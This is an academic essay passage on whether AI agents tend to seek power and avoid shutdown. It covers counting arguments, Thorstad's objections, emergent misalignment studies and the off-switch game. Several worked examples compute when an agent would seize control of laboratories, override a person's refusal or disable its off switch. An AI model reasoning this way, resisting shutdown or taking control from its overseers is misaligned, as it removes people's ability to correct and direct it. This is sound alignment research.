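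None of these agents behaves as though training had picked its goal at random, with every goal in the set equally likely. A goal picked that way would give the states in a test level unrelated rewards, and an agent pursuing it would look aimless to us. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked what agents do in levels where the intended goal and a simpler proxy recommend different moves. The agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the proxy, although nobody had used the proxy in training, so their mistakes were systematic. The equal-chances assumption is therefore false for the learners we can inspect, and we need to know whether systematic mistakes tend to favour staying switched on and gaining resources.

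One experiment suggests that training might favor goals that value resources. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. It had learned to pursue a means as an end. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal and to bring reward more often during training, and useful means have both properties. If this is common, goals that value resources would be more probable than a symmetric prior implies, but one maze game is weak evidence that it is common.

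The same experiments cast doubt on whether there is always a single goal to find. Each CoinRun agent has an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how well the agent is doing. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies.

### From staying on to catastrophe

One of Thorstad's three objections to theorems of this family is that they replace the premise that needs proving with a weaker one. An argument that machines will disempower humanity must show that many of them would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but the theorems show only that agents keep options open or avoid shutdown. Thorstad's 2024 paper raises this objection against Krakovna and Kramar by name.

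Thorstad places shutdown avoidance at a later stage of the argument. It is a reply to the objection that we could switch off a machine that was trying to take over, and gives no reason to expect machines to try. An agent better able to achieve its goals might use that ability to help people, drink green tea or save the whales. A preference for keeping options open might even count against disempowering humanity, because, as Gallow argues, a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options.

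The objection succeeds against anyone who treats the theorem as a proof of catastrophe. The gap between the two is a little wider than Thorstad suggests. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, shutting down is one of the agent's own actions, and there are no other people. They prove that most compatible goals give the agent no reason to switch itself off. Whether it would stop a person from reaching the switch depends on what it would lose by resisting, which the model leaves out.

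But the narrower conclusion about shutdown matters even if no catastrophe follows, because proposals for machines that are unsure of their values rely on the machine accepting shutdown.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the danger would be easy to remove if the theorems described it correctly. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. With 100 states to settle in outside and 900 in Dreamland, a patient agent with an exchangeable reward distribution would have its best state in Dreamland 90 per cent of the time.

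Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case we can make agents safe by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents do, and the argument about shutdown also loses its basis.

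Turner answers a similar complaint in *MDPs are not subjective*. Critics had suggested that we could reverse the theorem's conclusion by describing the "game over" screen in Pac-Man as a vast number of different states. Turner replies that we can't choose the number of states, because the rules of the game and the way the agent receives its observations determine it. The suggestion is therefore a false factual claim about the agent. Turner adds that if it were true, optimal policies really would tend to make the agent die immediately.

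This deals with Dreamland as a trick of description, but Thorstad proposes to build the extra states, and for that case Turner's answer agrees with the first of Thorstad's two choices. A better reply accepts most of the second. Dreamland's chance of being best depends on how many separate values the learner gives to states, and so on how the learner generalises. If it assigns one reward to all of Dreamland, then Dreamland counts as a single state, and its chance of being best falls from 90 per cent to 1 in 101. If the learner also sorts the 100 outside states into only four kinds, each with its own reward, that chance rises to one in five.

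So a counting argument can survive the objection if it counts the differences that the learner's goals recognise. The result of Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* also depended on which differences counted, since rewarding kinds of item instead of whole screens reduced an enormous majority to three to one. An agent trained on human concerns would plausibly distinguish many more things it could do in the world than ways of being off, but this is a claim about learners that the structure of the environment alone cannot establish.

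A real Dreamland also might not be safe. In the model, an agent inside Dreamland can't affect anything outside it. But a real Dreamland would run on computers that somebody has to power and could turn off, so an agent that wanted to stay there for a long time might have a reason to secure the power supply before going in.

### Goals an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's remaining objection, the one about the old lady, is that permuted values tell us little about an agent that learned its values. Thorstad adds that a longer list of crimes makes no difference. If helping her is worth 1, robbing her −100, blackmail −150 and murder −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four options make a crime the best option. But a decent person is hardly any more likely to have become a criminal because there are more crimes to choose from.

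In the bound, each additional crime adds one to n but has a very large K. If each of the three swaps has a K of a million, S is 0.000003, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The objection therefore defeats any argument that bases a forecast on a count without a claim about K.

The best reply is that the example concerns a choice most people have a great deal of evidence about. People grow up learning what others think of robbery, so the original and permuted values do not fit the data equally well. The theorem applies to situations where such evidence is lacking, and the example doesn't show that K is large in those situations.

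Thorstad would answer that broadly trained systems seldom run out of evidence. Thorstad expects the range of misgeneralisations to narrow as systems become more capable and see more environments, much as it does in people. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave the correct moral reasons. An agent in a maze may hoard keys, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. This is a good reason not to use a symmetric prior for language models, since the text they learn from discusses shutdown, power and robbery at length. But a model's explanation of what would be right is weak evidence about what it will do.

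In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how much such text matters. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the material about AI. They gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, but useful for many goals. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and the rest from textbooks.

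| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up about 1 per cent of the text, and none of them matched the textbook questions. On the article questions, the stories of aligned AI lowered the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about eight. The difference persisted after further training of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these stories chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI also chose misaligned actions less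 often than the model trained on ordinary text.

We should be careful with the higher figures, because a model answering at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The questions also measure what a model predicts an AI assistant will do, which may not reflect any goal the model would pursue as an agent. Even so, these models had a prior about shutdown and resources that was neither symmetric nor determined by which actions are right or wrong. A small amount of text could change this prior substantially, and the change generalised to questions the text did not cover.

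The effects of bad training data can spread in the same way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as risky financial advice. The models then gave worse answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This weakens Thorstad's suggestion that serious misgeneralisation depends on very simple systems, since these models had 32 billion parameters and could already discuss ethics. It does not weaken Thorstad's further point that no known example comes near the degree of error needed for catastrophe.

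The stability of such effects is disputed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on a difference in answer length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. If an incidental feature like length can determine how a model generalises, a value of K measured on one training set may be of very little use for predicting K on another.

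### Errors that every hypothesis shares

Thorstad's objection and the evidence on inductive bias both suggest that learned values are far from symmetric. For an agent with a value posterior, that is reassuring only if the bias favours the correct values. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents misgeneralised consistently across training runs with different random starting points. Suppose we trained ten agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and used their ten goals as value hypotheses. Probably all ten would pursue the corner instead of the cheese. The resulting posterior would put almost all its probability on a false hypothesis, and training ten more agents would only make that hypothesis look better supported.

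Zhang and colleagues found something similar in language models. They trained one model on the same risky financial advice with several different learning schedules, hoping that some runs would fit the training answers equally well but behave better elsewhere. None did so to a meaningful extent. The model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well it behaved on that question afterwards, so the errors were partly predictable from the model that all the runs started from. Agreement among value hypotheses that come from the same starting model is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

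If all of an agent's hypotheses share an error, the agent can have less reason to consult people than it would with a symmetric posterior. In the room behind the right-hand door, an agent with independent, uniform rewards expects to gain 1/4 from being told the rewards before it chooses. If all its hypotheses agree that D is best, it expects to gain nothing from being told, even if D is the worst of the four.

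## Does any result hold for every posterior, whatever its shape?

Learning can make a value posterior so lopsided that counting permuted goals is little help in predicting what the agent will do. Tarsney proves one result that holds whatever the posterior's shape. If one of two positions offers everything the other does and something better in every direction, any agent that isn't completely indifferent to what happens prefers that position. Few real choices clearly meet this condition, and whether they do depends partly on how we describe their outcomes.

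### Positions and lotteries

Tarsney models choices as decision trees, which have points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides with fixed probabilities, and final outcomes at the ends of the branches. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its choice points, and it can include tossing a coin. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every final outcome. We can therefore describe any position in the tree by the set of lotteries the agent can still get from there.

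Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the agent compares two positions by the best expected utility it could get from each. The agent gets no rewards along the way, so the model doesn't rely on Turner and colleagues' assumption that the agent maximises a discounted sum.

Tarsney draws the agent's utility function from a distribution that meets three requirements. It must be exchangeable. It must be regular, which means that every region of possible utility functions has positive probability. It must also give probability zero to flat utility functions, which score all outcomes equally, because an agent with one has no goal.

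A ranking of positions can then be instrumentally convergent in three degrees. Offered a choice between a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked position, an agent with a random utility function is

- at least as likely to choose the higher one, if the ranking is weakly convergent
- more likely to choose the higher one, if it is strictly convergent
- certain to choose the higher one, or at least has probability 1 of doing so, if it is absolutely convergent.

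The claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the three requirements. If two positions are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

### More in every direction

In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another because it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. By Proposition 1, this ranking by inclusion is strictly convergent. The agent can't do worse in the larger position, since its favourite lottery from the smaller one is still available. For any extra lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller position, and so do all utility functions close enough to that one. Regularity gives this group a positive probability, which makes the ranking strict.

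For example, suppose the agent from the two doors must choose between the room, which leads to B, C or D, and a corridor that leads only to B. If the rewards are independent and uniform, C or D is best two thirds of the time, and the agent takes the room. Otherwise B is best, and the agent tosses a coin because both options lead there. It therefore takes the room five times in six. But an agent that is already sure B is best has no reason to prefer the room.

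Interiority is a stricter condition. It requires every lottery in the smaller position to lie strictly inside the set that the larger position offers, so that the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other and still have a lottery in that set. Each lottery in the smaller position must therefore give every outcome some chance, because the agent can't take probability away from an outcome that has none.

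Proposition 2 states that this ranking is absolutely convergent. If the utility function isn't constant, some outcome has higher utility than another, and moving a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one improves the agent's best lottery in the smaller position. The larger position offers this improved lottery, so the agent strictly prefers the larger position.

This argument doesn't use exchangeability or regularity. It applies to each utility function separately, including one that an agent gets by averaging its value hypotheses. So an agent that will learn nothing more prefers the larger position whatever its posterior looks like, as long as the mean reward isn't flat. The result also doesn't require a common scale for the hypotheses. Changing the scale changes the average, but the agent still prefers the larger position unless the new average is flat.

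Suppose a plot of land will become an orchard, a pond or a playground, each with probability one third, and an agent could gain enough influence to move up to a tenth of the probability from any outcome to any other. Under one value hypothesis the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and under the other 0, 0.5 and 1. If the hypotheses are equally likely, each outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so an agent that can't learn more has no use for the influence.

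If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the means are 0.51, 0.5 and 0.49. The agent now expects 0.5 without the influence and 0.502 with it. This looks like a negligible gain, but suppose that trying to get the influence carries a risk p of making the playground certain. The agent tries if

(1 − p) × 0.502 + p × 0.49 > 0.5

which means p below one in six. An agent that is certain of the first hypothesis has exactly the same limit, because its scores are the same apart from a change of scale. Hypotheses that almost cancel therefore give no protection here.

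If an agent expects to learn which hypothesis is true before it uses its influence, it prefers the larger position even if the mean is exactly flat, because under either hypothesis it would get 0.6 with the influence and 0.5 without. This assumes that it learns as much in one position as in the other, which may be false if gaining the influence makes people stop talking to it.

### Relabelled copies

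Two positions often lead to different outcomes, so neither includes all the other's lotteries. Tarsney's third notion of power, permuted inclusion, handles these cases as Turner and colleagues do, by relabelling outcomes. One position has at least as much power as another if it includes a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more power if it also includes other lotteries.

Proposition 3 states that this ranking is weakly convergent. Under an exchangeable distribution, a set of lotteries and its relabelled copy are equally likely to contain the better option, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. Strict convergence isn't guaranteed, because the extra lotteries may never change which position the agent chooses. Suppose one position gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second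 position contains a copy of the first, with the first two outcomes swapped, plus another lottery. But an agent takes the first position if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the second position if it has the opposite preference. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is equally likely to choose either position.

A fourth notion requires the copy to lie strictly inside the larger set, and Proposition 4 shows that this restores strict convergence. For example, suppose one position gives the first of three outcomes a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, and leaves the agent no further choice. The second position starts with 0.6 on the second outcome and 0.2 on each of the others, but lets the agent shift at most 0.1 of the probability between outcomes. If the three scores are independent and uniform, about 58 per cent of agents choose the second position.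 An agent whose posterior makes it confident that only the first outcome matters chooses the first position, which gives that outcome a probability of 0.6 rather than at most 0.3.

| The larger position offers | Convergence for random goals | For an agent with any posterior |
|---|---|---|
| All the same lotteries and more (inclusion) | Strict | Never worse |
| All the same lotteries, strictly inside its own set (interiority) | Absolute | Strictly better unless the mean is flat |
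| A relabelled copy and more (permuted inclusion) | Weak | No guarantee |
| A relabelled copy, strictly inside its own set | Strict | No guarantee |

### Ruling one out or making one likelier

No measure of power that ranks every pair of positions can be even weakly convergent (Proposition 5). The proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

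If nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is a disaster worth 0, the first position guarantees a score of 1 and the second gives 11/12. If one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0, the first gives 1/9 and the second 1/4. The disaster or the success is equally likely to be any of the ten outcomes, so both distributions are exchangeable. They aren't regular, but regular distributions can come as close to them as we like. Any ranking of the two positions is therefore wrong for one of these distributions.

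Tarsney considers a natural candidate for a complete measure, which is the highest probability the agent could give a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. For the ten outcomes, this is about 0.56 for the first position and 0.58 for the second, but an agent trying to avoid the single disaster still chooses the first. POWER avoids this problem only because it changes with the reward distribution.

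This also matters for an agent that is unsure of its own values. If it believes that exactly one of the ten outcomes would be a disaster, has no idea which, and will find out in time to act, it wants a veto. If it believes instead that exactly one would be a success, it wants the power to promote a single outcome. So even an exchangeable posterior doesn't determine what counts as power for the agent. If it will never find out, it is indifferent between the two powers in both cases.

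### A cure, with or without people in control

Whether one position includes another also depends on what we count as an outcome. Suppose an agent is looking for a cure for a disease. Depending on how hard it tries, it can make the probability of a cure anything from 10 to 60 per cent if it works under human direction, or from 0 to 90 per cent if it seizes control of the world's laboratories.

If the only outcomes are "cure" and "no cure", everything the agent can achieve under direction lies strictly inside what it can achieve by seizing control. The proof of Proposition 2 also works with two outcomes, so every agent whose mean reward isn't flat prefers to seize control. Even an agent that wants the disease to continue prefers to seize control, because it could then guarantee that there is no cure.

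Now suppose there are three outcomes: a cure with people in control, a cure without people in control, and no cure with people in control. If the agent seizes the laboratories and finds nothing, it hands them back. Working under direction gives up to a 60 per cent chance of the first outcome and no chance of the second. Seizing control gives up to a 90 per cent chance of the second and no chance of the first. Neither position offers every lottery that the other does, so Propositions 1 and 2 no longer apply.

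The agent's choice then depends on its posterior. Let a cure with people in control be worth 1 and no cure be worth 0. Suppose that under one hypothesis, with probability q, only the cure matters, so a cure without people in control is also worth 1. Under the other hypothesis, a cure without people in control is worth 0. Its mean reward is then q, so the agent seizes control if 0.9q > 0.6, which means q is above two thirds. If that outcome is instead worth −10 under the second hypothesis, the agent seizes control only if q is above about 97 per cent. So the agent may still seize control when inclusion fails, and we have to look at its values to tell whether it will.

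We could restore inclusion by letting the agent give back control after it has found the cure. If outcomes specify only who is in control at the end, an agent that seizes the laboratories now can still reach every outcome it could reach by working under direction, and has a higher chance of reaching the best one. But people may also care whether they were in control all along. If outcomes specify that too, inclusion fails again, because no strategy that begins by seizing control can lead to an outcome in which people were always in control.

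Describing outcomes in more detail matters only if the agent's mean reward depends on that detail. If two outcomes have the same mean reward, we can merge them without changing what the agent does. So the strong result covers an agent that is indifferent, on average, to how it gained power and who lost it, provided that inclusion or interiority holds after we merge those outcomes.

Tarsney's argument that survival gives an agent more power needs the same check. A surviving agent could presumably do nothing, and so get the same lottery over outcomes as if it had been destroyed. This works if the outcomes concern, say, the number of paperclips, but not if they include whether the agent is still running, because idling and being destroyed then lead to different outcomes.

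### Gallow's random desires

Gallow calls a decision "small world" if two acts could lead to the same outcome, and "grand world" if they never could, because each outcome includes the act the agent chose. Gallow argues that a superintelligent agent would face grand world decisions. For instance, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take over the world, and the model shouldn't exclude that preference.

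In a grand world decision, no two acts offer the same lottery, so inclusion and interiority never hold. Gallow proves that for every act in such a decision, some desires make it the uniquely best choice. This can fail in a small world. If an agent can bring about each outcome for certain, no desires make it strictly better to gamble on those outcomes. But in a grand world, the agent might prefer the gamble because it likes not knowing what will happen.

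To forecast what Sia, the imagined superintelligence, would choose, Gallow draws the value of each outcome at random. The values are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two one-off acts. If we treat seizing the laboratories and working under direction as two such acts, the forecast is 50 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when we counted only cures.

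Gallow does find three biases. One is that, with three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to any of several outcomes is worth their average, which tends to be closer to the middle than the value of a single outcome. Suppose the values follow a bell curve, one act has a certain outcome, and each of two others leads to one of four equally likely outcomes. The certain act is best about 40 per cent of the time and worst about as often, while each of the others is best about 30 per cent of the time.

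In many simple cases, Sia is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. Suppose it can keep its desires and choose between two prizes later, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three, because two of the three outcomes involve keeping them.

The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, for much the same reason. Gallow points out that this isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With randomly drawn desires, it is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible outcomes.

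Gallow thinks none of this makes power or resources likely goals in general. A bias towards an act also need not make the act likely, because when there are many options, even the most probable one can be very improbable. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

The first bias disappears if the uncertainty is the agent's own. An agent that uses Gallow's distribution as its posterior, and will learn nothing more, expects the same value from every act. But the third bias carries over to an agent that expects to learn its values before its later choices, as in the example of the two doors.

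The independence assumption also seems too strong for most goals. An agent that wants a cure will probably value one found under direction about as much as one found by force, unless it has a particular reason to care how it was found. If the difference in value is small compared with the value of the cure, Sia will nearly always choose the more effective method, as in the version with two outcomes. Gallow is right not to assume that the difference is zero, but drawing the two values independently makes it as large as the difference between two unrelated outcomes, which is an equally substantial assumption about what the agent wants.

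### Is power useful by definition?

Gallow complains that it's easy to define power so that it must be useful, for instance as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up. The ability to dance the Macarena is also useful if you give up nothing for it, but nobody expects superintelligent machines to learn the dance. A forecast has to consider whether power is worth what the agent must give up to pursue it, as well as whether it is useful, a distinction that Thorstad also draws. Gallow gives the example of someone who would find a billion dollars useful but won't spend their life trying to get it.

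Tarsney replies that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but still informative. They imply that an agent may give something up, or take a risk, to reach a more powerful position, as the agent did in the example of the orchard, pond and playground. With some idealisation, they also explain why more specific goals are useful, such as survival, money, computing power and information, which never hurts if the agent gives up nothing to get it. Tarsney admits that real options rarely stand in the relations the propositions require, because most actions rule out something that other actions leave possible.

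The reply answers the charge of triviality, but it leaves open whether the agent must give up options to gain power. Inclusion requires that the more powerful position close off nothing the agent could otherwise have had. In the version with three outcomes, an agent that seized control gave up the chance of a cure with people in control. Proposition 2 guarantees that an agent would accept some risk to reach a position that keeps all its options open, but it doesn't establish whether such a position is available.

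### Absolute power

Tarsney thinks the theorems predict more about agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so no expected utility maximiser can do better in another position. Falling slightly short of absolute power matters little, because an agent's expected utility changes continuously with the lotteries on offer. The theorems predict much less in a world with many strong competitors, because seeking power there is dangerous and closes off other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

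How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its utility function. Suppose the ten outcomes are equally likely if the agent does nothing, and a failed attempt to gain absolute power leads to an outcome worth 0. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 has an expected score of 0.1 if it does nothing, so it will try if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster, and values every other outcome at 1, has an expected score of 0.9 if it does nothing, so it will try only if the chance is above 90 per cent.

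The argument about absolute power also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Tarsney notes that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish them finely enough. If one outcome in the cure example is that people stay in control throughout, an agent that takes control from them can never bring it about, even if the agent comes very close to absolute power. The probability of that outcome is then 0, rather than slightly below 1, so the argument from small shortfalls doesn't apply. An agent that values that outcome above all others may therefore turn down a position from which it could bring about everything else.

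The problem comes from how the agent gains the power. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from anyone. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, so that one agent's gain is another's loss. The model doesn't establish how often gaining power means disempowering others.

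Tarsney also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. Such an agent might refuse even a position that is better in every direction, so no goal would be absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that weak and strict convergence could survive, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that has learned its values from people, because its posterior may give the two attitudes very different probabilities.

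## If the value hypotheses agree on gaining power, is asking about it worthless?

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses than by choosing immediately. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free information never has a negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Its value can be zero, though. A taxi driver who has to cross the same bridge whatever the address does no better by learning the address before crossing. Similarly, asking people about gaining power may be worth almost nothing to an agent if gaining it is the best choice under nearly all its value hypotheses.

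### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can pick one of several actions now, or first learn the answer to a question and then pick. Write E[f] for the expected utility of action f now, and E[f | e] for its expected utility once the agent has learned the answer e. The theorem states that

sum over answers of P(e) × (highest E[f | e]) ≥ highest E[f]

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each answer, while on the right it must use a single action for every answer. Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the proof amounts to the fact that the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima. The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever the answer is. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that "look before you leap" is therefore slightly wrong as advice. They say an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question, and that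 looking first is rational only as a way of doing that.

The theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing to learn, and that learning doesn't change its options or utilities. Schwarz gives the example of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography and sensibly turns down a free summary of the novel's plot, since knowing the villain would spoil it. The theorem also assumes that choosing to ask doesn't affect which answer is true.

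The agent must also be certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent with doubts about its own updating can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information. Sophisticated machines may well have such doubts, because exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome, as some designers might want, also sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them.

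### Whether to go right, and where to go afterwards

Suppose the right door now leads to n final states instead of three, and the left door still leads only to A. The rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. The agent expects to learn the rewards once it is in the room behind the right door, so it goes right and expects a reward of n/(n + 1).

It could put two questions to people. One is whether to go right at all. If it could ask that before moving, it would go left whenever A was the best of all n + 1 states, and would expect (n + 1)/(n + 2). The gain is

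(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

The other question is which final state the agent should choose once it is in the room. Without an answer, it would choose blindly and get 1/2 on average, so the answer is worth n/(n + 1) − 1/2.

| Final states on the right | Probability that the right door is best | Gain from asking whether to go right | Gain from asking later where to go |
|---|---|---|---|
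| 3 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.009 | 0.40 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.49 |

In the last row, A has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the best state, and when it is, it beats the best state on the right by an average of only 1/101. Multiplying the two gives the gain of 1/10,100.

Asking usually takes time. If it delays everything by one step, the agent asks whether to go right only if γ is above 1 − 1/(n + 1)², which is about 0.94 for three states and 0.9999 for 99. An agent with 99 states and a γ of 0.99 would therefore not wait even one step to ask whether to go right, but once in the room, it would wait up to 67 steps to hear where to go next.

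When the value hypotheses agree on gaining power, the agent can still care a great deal about what people want but have no reason to ask them until it has that power.

### A hypothesis that objects

Now add a hypothesis, with probability q, that everything behind the right door is worth 10 less. It might represent the possibility that people would strongly object to the agent being in that position. With 99 states on the right, an agent that goes right without asking expects 0.99 − 10q, and one that goes left expects 0.5.

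If q is 5 per cent, the right door is worth 0.49, so an agent that can't ask goes left. One that can ask first has a 95 per cent chance of hearing that there is no objection, in which case it can take the best of all 100 states. Otherwise it goes left. It expects

0.95 × 0.990 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.97

so asking is worth about 0.47. The probability that the right door is best has fallen only from 99 to 94 per cent, but the value of asking has risen almost five-thousandfold.

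If q is 0.1 per cent, the right door is worth 0.98 and the agent goes right. Asking first would raise its expectation to about 0.99, a gain of about 0.01. That is still nearly a hundred times the gain without the extra hypothesis, but an agent that loses more than 0.01 by asking won't ask.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Write L for the loss under the extra hypothesis. The right door is normally better by 0.49 on average, so if the agent would otherwise go right, asking whether the hypothesis is true is worth

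q × (L − 0.49)

as long as L is above 0.49. With q at 0.1 per cent and L at 400, the answer is worth 0.40. With q at 5 per cent and L at only 0.3, it is worth nothing, because the right door would still be the better bet even if the hypothesis were true. The second agent is fifty times more likely to be facing an objection and has less reason to ask about it.

If the possible loss is large enough to keep the agent on the left, asking is worth 0.49 × (1 − q), because the agent is now asking permission for something it would otherwise forgo. For L = 10, the value of asking peaks at q = 4.9 per cent, the tipping point between the two cases, and is much lower when the agent is nearly certain either way.

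These numbers depend on a common scale for the hypotheses, and on the agent's having a hypothesis of this kind at all.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to shutdown. In their game, a robot can carry out an action that is worth an unknown amount U to a person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. The person knows U and switches the robot off exactly when U is negative. If the robot would otherwise have acted, waiting gains it

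P(U < 0) × (average loss when U < 0)

If the robot would otherwise have switched itself off, its expected gain from waiting is the probability that U is positive times the average benefit when U is positive. Either way, the robot strictly prefers to wait whenever U could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this exactly analogous to Good's result, since the robot learns the sign of U from the person's decision.

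*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) further develops an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything between −40 and 60 to her, then booking is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The extra 0.5 comes from a 10 per cent chance of avoiding an average loss of 5.

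Asking whether to go right has the same form, with U as the advantage of the right door over the left. So the off-switch theorem applies to the agent at the doors and guarantees that asking has positive value. But the theorem sets no minimum above zero, so a value of 0.0001 satisfies it as well as 0.47 does.

When the incentive to defer is small, a low rate of human error is enough to remove it. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. In the second example, deferring to her is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. At the two doors, with three states on the right, deferring is better as long as people are wrong less than one time in seven. With 99 states, they must be wrong less than about one time in 5,000. Adding the hypothesis with a loss of 10 and a probability of 0.1 per cent raises that limit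 to about 2 per cent.

Neth points out that Rob still meets all of Good's conditions in this example, so Rob never does worse by hearing Alice's answer. But deferring to her also takes away Rob's option of booking the hotel after she refuses. If Alice errs 2 per cent of the time and Rob is free to ignore her, Rob books the hotel whatever she says. Her answer is then worth nothing to Rob, and being bound by it would lower Rob's expected utility by about 0.3. Whether Rob lets itself be overruled therefore depends on its prior. The game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify values correctly, but Neth argues that specifying the right prior is probably just as hard. This objection seems right, and agreement among the hypotheses makes it more serious, because the agent then attributes almost any refusal to human error.

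People can also appear to make mistakes when they haven't. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers someone choosing between two options they can't compare. They may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that assumes they have complete preferences will interpret this as a mistake. The paper proposes letting people say that they can't compare the options.

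Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants strengthens the incentive but makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should be confident enough not to offer the child an off switch.

The agent may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with some code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of an operating system, and only the user knows which version is installed. Running code that matches has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new. Running old code on the new version has a payoff of −1, and running new code on the old version crashes the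 computer, with a payoff of −5.

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old version and accept on the new, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75, because the user can't see the code and on the old version would have refused old code that worked. So the assistant is right not to consult her about old code, even though it shares her goal and she makes no errors.

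If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, it could always defer to her without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information without telling her everything, or giving the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch game to several machines and finds that, in particular cases, they defer when given suitable beliefs about the game and about human rationality.

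### Learning without deferring

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot's only source of information is the person's use of the switch, an important limitation that they acknowledge. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide.

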